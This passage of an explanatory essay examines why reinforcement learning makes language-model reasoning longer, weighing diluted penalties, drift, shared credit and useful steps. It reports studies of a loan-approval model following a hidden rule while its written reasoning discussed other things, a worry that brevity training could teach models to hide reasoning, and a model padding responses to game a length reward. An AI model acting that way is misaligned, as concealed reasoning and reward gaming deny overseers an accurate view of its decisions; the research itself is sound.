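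In a second, more direct test, Hao and colleagues trained models on the same correct solutions with and without an opening restatement. On GSM8K, restatements raised one Qwen model's score from 90.8% to 94.2% and another's from 90.3% to 93.1%. The distilled DeepSeek model scored slightly lower with restatements, at 78.2% compared with 80.5%, although the two versions were level under more lenient marking. On MathQA, another set of maths problems, all three models did better with restatements. Restatements that seem redundant can therefore be worth keeping, though not for every model.

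Restating the question is also different from repeating a conclusion, because repeated text can make mistakes easier to access as well as useful information. If line 2 of the pen problem contains the error 6 × 7 = 48, copying the question repeats the correct quantities, 6 and 7, but copying line 2 repeats the wrong product.

### Does unreadable reasoning help?

Some reasoning models write passages that people can't follow, then return to ordinary language for the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites an experiment in which the model QwQ's accuracy fell by 53% when it had to answer using only the readable part of its trace. But across 100 attempts at each question, the readability of a trace was almost uncorrelated with whether its answer was right.

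These results conflict less than they seem to. The experiment cut each trace where it became hard to read and made the model answer immediately, so the model lost everything that would have followed, readable or not. Traces tend to become less readable towards the end, so many of these cuts probably removed the last part of the calculation. The fall in accuracy shows that the model needed to continue, but doesn't show that the text had to be unreadable. A better test would replace the unreadable stretch with a readable version, or with dots of the same length.

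Sullivan and Koller show why an outcome reward allows unreadable text. The reward depends on the total probability of reaching the right answer across all traces, so training can change a trace's wording without affecting the reward. They also prove that limiting a model's drift from human language limits the reward it can get, and infer that clearer reasoning may reduce performance.

The proof is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it sounds, because its measure of drift includes the answer as well as the trace. Suppose people who write a certain kind of trace go on to the right answer 80% of the time. A model writes exactly the same traces but gets 99% of its answers right. Its drift, on their measure, is

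```
0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.01) ≈ 0.43
```

At 99.99% accuracy it rises to about 1.34, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though every trace remains perfectly readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They still count it as language drift because a trace that now leads to a different answer has changed in meaning.

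In their experiments, less readable reasoning was no more accurate. They trained three small models on GSM8K, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating written solutions. To measure readability, they had other models guess each final answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. Llama and Gemma produced traces that were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, and they were also less accurate. Llama scored 23% after reinforcement learning and 32% after imitation. The difference in readability remained when they compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen's traces stayed readable. It could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after it had answered.

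Reasoning text can also help a model without correctly describing the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes, using records of a search algorithm as the reasoning traces. Models trained on traces swapped between mazes did about as well as models trained on the correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Both did much better than models trained on solutions alone. The traces evidently helped for some reason other than recording the search correctly, perhaps by giving the model more computation before it answered.

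Some gibberish is an accident of sampling. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes traces in which a single random character, such as one from the Tibetan alphabet, interrupts a sentence. The model had usually given most of the probability to sensible continuations, often the word "the", but the software occasionally drew one of the many very unlikely tokens. The text that followed was mostly unaffected. In the worst-affected version of the model, 19.9% of responses contained suspected gibberish. Excluding extremely improbable tokens from the draw reduced this to 0.1%.

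These intrusions closely resemble random mutations, and they show that a trace can survive some of them. But the risk of an intrusion arises at every token, so adding redundant text would not lower the risk to the rest of the trace.

### More computation or protection?

An intron protects working code because changes to the intron do no harm, but changing a model's internal activations at a useful dot can make its answer wrong. *Reading Between the Dots* describes an experiment in which researchers put the activations stored at the dots in one question into another question. For example, both questions might ask for a composer's age at death plus the same number, but name different composers. With 100 dots, the model gave the answer to the question the activations came from about 13% of the time. For the equations, the swap changed the model's answer in about 35% of cases, usually to something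 that was wrong for both questions.

The damage depended on which dots the researchers changed. For the questions with two facts, they identified the 12 positions where they could decode the first fact in at least 15% of examples. Replacing the activations there had 93% of the effect of replacing them at all the filler positions, while replacing them at the other 41 had little effect. The answer therefore depended on information at a few positions, whereas if the dots were backups, the model might have kept equally good copies of the fact at all of them. This makes those few positions more like exons, even though the token at each was only a dot.

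Filler can also raise accuracy in undamaged traces, because the extra computation gives the model a better chance of getting the answer right. Protection would be a separate benefit. To detect it, researchers could put the same error into traces with and without filler, and compare how much accuracy each kind loses relative to its undamaged version. If filler raised accuracy by ten points whether or not there was an error, it would have added computation but no protection. If it helped more when there was an error, it might have protected the answer as well. The same comparison would work for restated questions, which are more likely to show protection because they give the model a clean copy of the numbers it needs to start again.

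## Why does reinforcement learning preserve redundant steps?

Language models write redundant steps before any reinforcement learning, so training does not have to introduce them. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths questions to the base model that DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "wait" and stopped to verify its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but its responses with this behaviour were not necessarily more accurate than those without it.

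Three explanations for why training keeps redundant steps resemble theories of bloat in genetic programming. Long responses may dilute the penalty for a wrong answer, as introns dilute the damage from mutation. Training may not penalize length, so that traces get longer by drift. Or redundant steps may be rewarded for correct answers they did not help produce, as hitchhiking code spreads with the useful code beside it. A simpler possibility is that responses grow because some of the added steps improve the answers.

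### A fixed penalty spread over more tokens

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which uses the advantage formula from the pen-problem discussion. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, then over the G responses in the group. Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, training tries to maximise

```
(1 / G) · Σᵢ (1 / |oᵢ|) · Σₜ ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ
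```

- `|oᵢ|` is the number of tokens in response i.
- `ρᵢₜ` is the model's current probability for token t of that response, divided by its probability when the model wrote the response.
- `Aᵢ` is the advantage, which is the same for every token in the response.

Each token's weight is the response's advantage divided by its length in tokens, Aᵢ / |oᵢ|. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token's weight is −0.005 when the response is 200 tokens long and −0.0005 when it is 2,000. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer response a tenth as strongly.

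This works like fixed-number mutation, because every wrong response receives the same total penalty, so padding reduces the penalty on each token. If the model writes 6 × 7 = 48 in a 2,000-token response, the update discourages that mistake less than it would in a 200-token response.

So padding can protect a habit from training when that habit leads to wrong answers. In a right response, padding weakens the reinforcement of the steps that produced the answer. With an advantage of +1, for example, padding the response from 200 to 2,000 tokens cuts each token's credit from 0.005 to 0.0005. Padding may also protect a good step in a wrong response, but good steps should be more common in right ones.

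Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones. *R2PO* (2026) reports a small difference of this kind. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to school maths problems averaged 295 tokens, up from 281, while correct ones stayed at 212. This is weak evidence because only 100 problems were tested, and the problems the model still got wrong may have been harder.

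Two more experiments suggest that learning from wrong answers makes responses longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model wrote longer responses when it learned from both right and wrong responses than from right ones alone. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training only on negative advantages reproduced the early growth in length, but training only on positive advantages did not. Neither result shows that the division by length caused the growth.

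### Is the division by length really to blame?

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of the response length and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method. Responses got longer under both as the reward rose. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, but grew much less under Dr. GRPO, which also produced substantially shorter wrong answers to test problems.

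However, Dr. GRPO's correction changed two things at once. In the Countdown experiment, dividing by the standard deviation on its own made responses grow faster, so some of the improvement may have come from removing that division.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object to the dilution argument in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. A longer response has a larger denominator but also more terms in the sum. If all 2,000 terms are −1, their average is −1, the same as for 200 terms. This is correct for the response as a whole, but the dilution argument is about each token's share, which does fall as the response gets longer.

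Fatemi and colleagues attribute the growth to changes in the probability of the special token that ends a response. The update lowers this probability after a wrong answer, which makes the model more likely to keep writing, and raises it after a right one. This could lengthen wrong answers even without division by length. The two explanations are compatible, because the division would strengthen the effect by giving the token that ends a 200-token wrong response ten times the penalty of the one that ends a 2,000-token wrong response.

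### What happened when researchers changed the weights?

Diluted penalties don't seem to be the main cause of growth, because responses can grow even when every token has equal weight. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a rule that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token in a long wrong response gets the same penalty as one in a short wrong response to the same question. The model's responses still grew throughout stable training.

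Dividing by length did seem to affect which responses contained the extra text. Under GRPO's usual averaging, the same model's wrong responses tended to be much longer than its right ones. Nohara and colleagues attribute this to too little suppression of long wrong responses.

Nohara and colleagues also tried a method that samples 16 responses and learns only from the eight shortest. This should have made the model more concise, but its responses became longer than in training without the filter. They suspect that the filter removed the penalty for long wrong responses. That would be the extreme case of dilution, in which every token in those responses has a weight of zero. The filter also removed the credit for long right responses, so if this explanation is correct, losing the penalty must have had the larger effect.

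In another test, removing the division by length had the opposite effect to Dr. GRPO. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) modified a related method called GSPO by multiplying each response's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. The table shows average response length in tokens and accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

| Model | GSPO | With the division cancelled |
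|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 tokens, 11.8% | 3,940 tokens, 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6,757 tokens, 76.7% | 11,014 tokens, 83.6% |

GSPO excludes more of the text in wrong responses than in right ones, so credit for right answers dominates its updates. Dividing by length then gives the most credit per token to short right answers, and responses shrink. Dividing by length can therefore lengthen or shorten responses, depending on whether wrong or right answers have more influence on the updates. Spreading penalties over more tokens probably contributes to longer responses under some training rules, but responses can grow without it.

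### Problems that the model never solves

Fatemi and colleagues make a stronger case for dilution in an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO uses a second model, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Each token gets credit or blame for changes in the prediction after it, and a setting called λ makes later changes count for less. With λ at 0.95, a change one token later counts 95% as much as an immediate one, and a change 100 tokens later counts about 0.6% as much.

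Suppose the prediction barely changes until the response ends, when the model receives a reward that differs from the prediction by R. The total credit then approaches R / (1 − λ) and stops growing, however long the response is. Dividing by the length T gives an average of about

```
R / (T · (1 − λ))
```

If R is −0.5, this is −0.05 at 200 tokens and −0.005 at 2,000. The objection to Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't apply here, because the sum no longer grows with the denominator. Nearly all the penalty also falls on the last few dozen tokens, so a long series of checks after a mistake could shield it from almost all of the penalty.

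This depends on the value model not detecting the mistake. If its prediction dropped sharply after 6 × 7 = 48, the penalty would fall there. The theorem allows the prediction to change by up to ε per token, which can shift the average penalty by up to ε / (1 − λ), or 20ε. At 2,000 tokens, an ε of only 0.00025 would be enough to cancel the average penalty of −0.005. The result is therefore more convincing for short responses than for long ones.

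To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a small distilled DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve after many attempts. As the responses grew longer, the loss, which training tries to reduce, fell. Every response was wrong and earned −0.5, so rewards for better reasoning cannot explain the growth.

The cause of the longer responses is harder to establish. The formula predicts a smaller loss for longer responses whatever made them longer, so the correlation alone does not show that dilution lengthened them. Penalties on the end token could also have done so.

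With GRPO, by contrast, responses to four such problems shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every response was wrong, so all the advantages were zero, and only a term that kept the model close to its original version still influenced training.

PPO can also shorten responses when the model solves some of the problems. Fatemi and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek models on eight competition problems with no length penalty. The smaller model's average response on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy from 84.2% to 81.0%. The larger model's average response fell from 3,718 tokens to 2,041, and its accuracy from 92.9% to 90.3%. This fits the formula, which favours shorter responses when R is positive.

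### A reward that ignores length

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* proposes a more general cause, a reward that ignores length. According to the paper's theorem, no policy (a rule for choosing the next step) with a finite expected stopping time is optimal under such a reward. The theorem is meant to hold for any training method.

The proof uses a simplified model of reasoning in which a problem requires K advances. At each step, the policy can stop, write an idle step such as a repeated check, or attempt an advance, which succeeds with probability p. It earns a reward of 1 if it has made at least K advances when it stops, and 0 otherwise. Any policy that stops after a finite time on average will sometimes stop before it has made K advances. The proof replaces it with a policy that keeps trying in those cases until it has made K advances. The new policy always succeeds, so the old one was not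 optimal.

But the new policy also stops. Suppose a problem requires K = 2 successful advances, and each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5. A policy can keep attempting advances until two have succeeded and then answer. This policy is always right and takes K / p = 4 steps on average. It is optimal and has a finite expected stopping time, which contradicts the theorem.

The theorem can hold only if the policy cannot tell whether its attempts have succeeded. Then stopping after a fixed number of steps always leaves some risk of failure. In the same example, the chance of having made fewer than two advances is 1.1% after 10 attempts and 0.002% after 20. More attempts always help in principle, but the benefit soon becomes too small for training to detect. Real models are probably somewhere between always and never knowing whether they have succeeded, since they can recognise some successes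 but are often confident when wrong.

Even then, the theorem assigns value to more attempts to advance but none to idle steps. It supports the weaker claim that an outcome reward does not necessarily remove steps that do nothing.

Drift could operate under that condition. Far more long traces than short ones end with "8 euros", just as most programs that do a given job are long. But a language model does not sample evenly from all the traces that reach the right answer. At every token it has some probability of stopping. Traces get longer only if training lowers that probability, and the number of long traces doesn't lower it by itself.

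If length were neutral, it should also drift both up and down. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports changes in both directions, though apparently for systematic reasons. Under plain GRPO, responses to questions about audio shrank almost to nothing because the model learned to answer without reasoning. Under the researchers' own reward, responses grew uncontrollably without the length penalty. The direction seems to depend on the task and the reward.

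Training software also usually limits the length of responses, so a longer response is more likely to be cut off before its answer and receive no reward. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of the responses at the start of training. The paper acknowledges that this may have selected against long responses.

### When more reasoning makes an answer worse

The theorem also assumes that no step undoes earlier progress and that every attempt has the same chance of success. Some of the paper's data look inconsistent with these assumptions. When the researchers sorted DeepSeek-R1's responses to MATH-500 by length, accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest tenths and 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3 still scored 84.4% in its longest tenth. But harder problems produce longer responses, and the 8,192-token limit may have cut off some of the longest, so these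 figures do not show how much harm the extra steps did.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re2*, controlled for problem difficulty by sampling 128 responses to each problem. Longer responses to the same problem were less accurate. The researchers then had the model continue from the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of wrong responses. In most cases, continuing from just the first 20% significantly reduced the model's chance of success compared with starting over, and longer openings reduced it further.

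A failed attempt can therefore make the next one less likely to succeed, contrary to the theorem. Length may often result from a bad start rather than cause the failure. But if some steps do lead the model to a wrong answer, an outcome reward will discourage them without measuring length.

That pressure does not always stop growth at the best length. Nohara and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with length penalties of different strengths. Its best score on the 2024 AIME was 24.7%, with about 6,600 tokens per response. Without a penalty it used over 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%.

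In many of the comparisons, the models that wrote more had a most common answer that was more often right, but their individual answers varied more, so any single response was less likely to match the most common one. If the extra text had mainly protected answers from chance errors, they should have varied less.

### Credit for everything in a right answer

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph attributes vestigial steps to shared credit, which makes them the counterpart of hitchhiking code.

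However, a useless step is also penalized when it appears in a wrong response. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right, so each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a useless smaller case appears in 2 of the 4 right responses and 6 of the 12 wrong ones, and all the responses have the same length, the credit and penalty cancel exactly. The step gains only if it appears in a larger share of right responses than of wrong ones. That might happen by chance, because the step used to be useful, or because the model tends to write it when it also reasons carefully.

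The credit and blame also cancel if all 16 responses contain the step. Training then has no response without the step for comparison, so it provides no evidence that the step is unnecessary. A step may therefore spread because it once accompanied success and remain after it stops being useful.

Biddulph tested the idea with a model that approves or rejects loan applications. Andy Arditi and colleagues had trained it to follow a hidden rule, such as approving applicants who mention that they are Canadian. The model learned the rule but wrote reasoning about other things. Arditi then forced the model to give its recommendation immediately. The table shows how often its recommendations agreed with the rule.

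| Condition | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then recommendation | 99.5% |
| Recommendation only, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Recommendation only, instructions no longer request reasoning | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the lower scores to the unfamiliar format. The improvement from 73.6% to 81.3% suggests that the format mattered. But if random guessing would agree with the rule half the time, the model kept only about 63% of its advantage over guessing even at 81.3%. The reasoning may have provided some of the advantage it lost, perhaps through a phrase that the model wrote only for Canadian applicants.

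Briefly training the model to answer without reasoning would show whether the format was the problem. Researchers could also give it reasoning written for a different application to see whether the content of the reasoning mattered.

Arditi and colleagues' results with other rules are better evidence that training follows correlations. After training, the model usually mentioned an attribute more if mentioning it had tended to accompany right decisions before training, and less if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. For example, if the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a negative net income, a model that discusses income will normally treat a high income as a good sign and make the wrong decision. Training can then discourage it from mentioning income, even though income determines the reward.

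*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* gives a more extreme example of useless text surviving training. Researchers trained small distilled DeepSeek models on school maths, sampling responses in a way that made unlikely tokens more common. In some runs, nonsense gradually spread through the traces while accuracy rose or stayed the same. The sums remained readable between the nonsense, and the nonsense didn't seem to help.

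This looks like hitchhiking, but the researchers also rewarded less predictable text in those runs. Without that reward, runs on the same problems produced little or no nonsense, though a longer run on other problems produced some. Certain tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred across independent runs, so chance association with right answers can't be the whole explanation.

### From hard problems to easy ones

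A step that is useful on hard problems may then spread to easy ones. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, looked for this in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. They chose competition problems that the model already solved in at least 28 of 32 attempts and tracked its responses to them through later training. Accuracy stayed nearly flat while responses kept getting longer. On one set of 26 problems, words of hesitation, words of checking and repeated phrases all became more common.

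When every response to an easy problem is right, all the GRPO advantages are zero, so GRPO cannot directly correct redundant steps or preserve the shorter solution. Updates from harder problems can still change the responses to easy ones, because the same weights produce both.

Training only on hard problems made the effect worse. After 400 training steps, responses to the 26 problems were 55% longer than the shortest average the model had reached while still solving them reliably, compared with 43% longer when training used the full mix of problems. Overall accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points in both cases.

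Vestigial steps would explain this result, because a model that is rewarded for checking its work on hard problems may start checking on other problems too. Diluted penalties could also contribute, since the model gets more hard problems wrong. The result is evidence against aimless drift, because the growth depended on which problems the training updates came from.

Wan and colleagues reduced the growth by training the model to imitate a slightly older version of itself on problems it had already solved. The excess length fell from 19.0% to −3.7%, and average accuracy was at least as good. Evidently, the model did not need to write more on easy problems to improve on hard ones.

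### Would a length penalty remove vestigial steps?

One reader of *Vestigial reasoning in RL* replied that a length penalty would mostly eliminate redundant steps, and Biddulph agreed. Even a small penalty per token favors the shorter of two responses that are equally likely to be right. With this penalty, the model in the loan task might eventually write no reasoning.

Biddulph nevertheless advises against this, because a model trained to be brief might learn to hide more reasoning in fewer words, and because vestigial text can offer clues about how the model acquired a habit. A more immediate problem is that, in the experiments, strong length penalties also removed reasoning that the model needed.

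A reward for hitting a target length can even create padding. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a model rewarded for responses close to a given number of tokens. With a target of 500, the model sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. After long training with a target of 50, it mostly stopped calculating and repeated its answer until the response reached the target length.

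Length penalties are also a poor way to find out why the steps were there, because they shorten responses whether the extra text came from diluted penalties, unpenalized length, shared credit or useful reasoning.

### Longer because the answers are better

Some responses grow longer simply because the extra steps help. If a model solves more problems when it tries a second method, an outcome reward will reinforce trying one. Nohara and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a hard test for it, rose almost continuously with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%. The longer responses under the modified GSPO were also more accurate. This resembles the early growth of evolved programs, when adding instructions is more likely to improve a program than removing them.

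A useful habit can produce many redundant steps. For example, training may preserve a model's habit of checking every calculation because a few of those checks correct mistakes.

This cannot explain all the growth, because responses also grew on four problems that the model never solved and on easy problems where its accuracy had stopped improving. The table compares the explanations.

| Explanation | Counterpart in programs | Prediction | Result so far |
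|---|---|---|---|
| Diluted penalties | Protection by introns | Equal token weights reduce growth, mainly in wrong responses | Dr. GRPO shortened wrong responses, but growth continued under another equal-weight rule |
| No cost for length | Drift | Length has no consistent direction | Length rose or fell according to the task and training method |
| Credit for the whole response | Hitchhiking | Steps that accompany success spread even if they are useless | The loan model mentioned attributes more or less often as predicted |
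| Better answers | Useful early growth | Growth stops when accuracy stops improving | Length and accuracy rose together on hard problems, but length also rose on easy ones |

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding the same useless sentence to some of the responses used in training. If shared credit makes redundant steps spread, the sentence should become more common when researchers add it only to correct responses, but not when they add it at random. If it spread when added at random, some other process would be responsible.

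A test of dilution would add the sentence many times to wrong responses and measure how quickly the model unlearned a particular mistake. The padding should slow the unlearning under GRPO's usual averaging but make little difference under equal token weights. This comparison would be the equivalent of Stevenson's change to the mutation rule. The experiments with different token weights measured length and accuracy, but not whether padding slowed the unlearning of particular mistakes.
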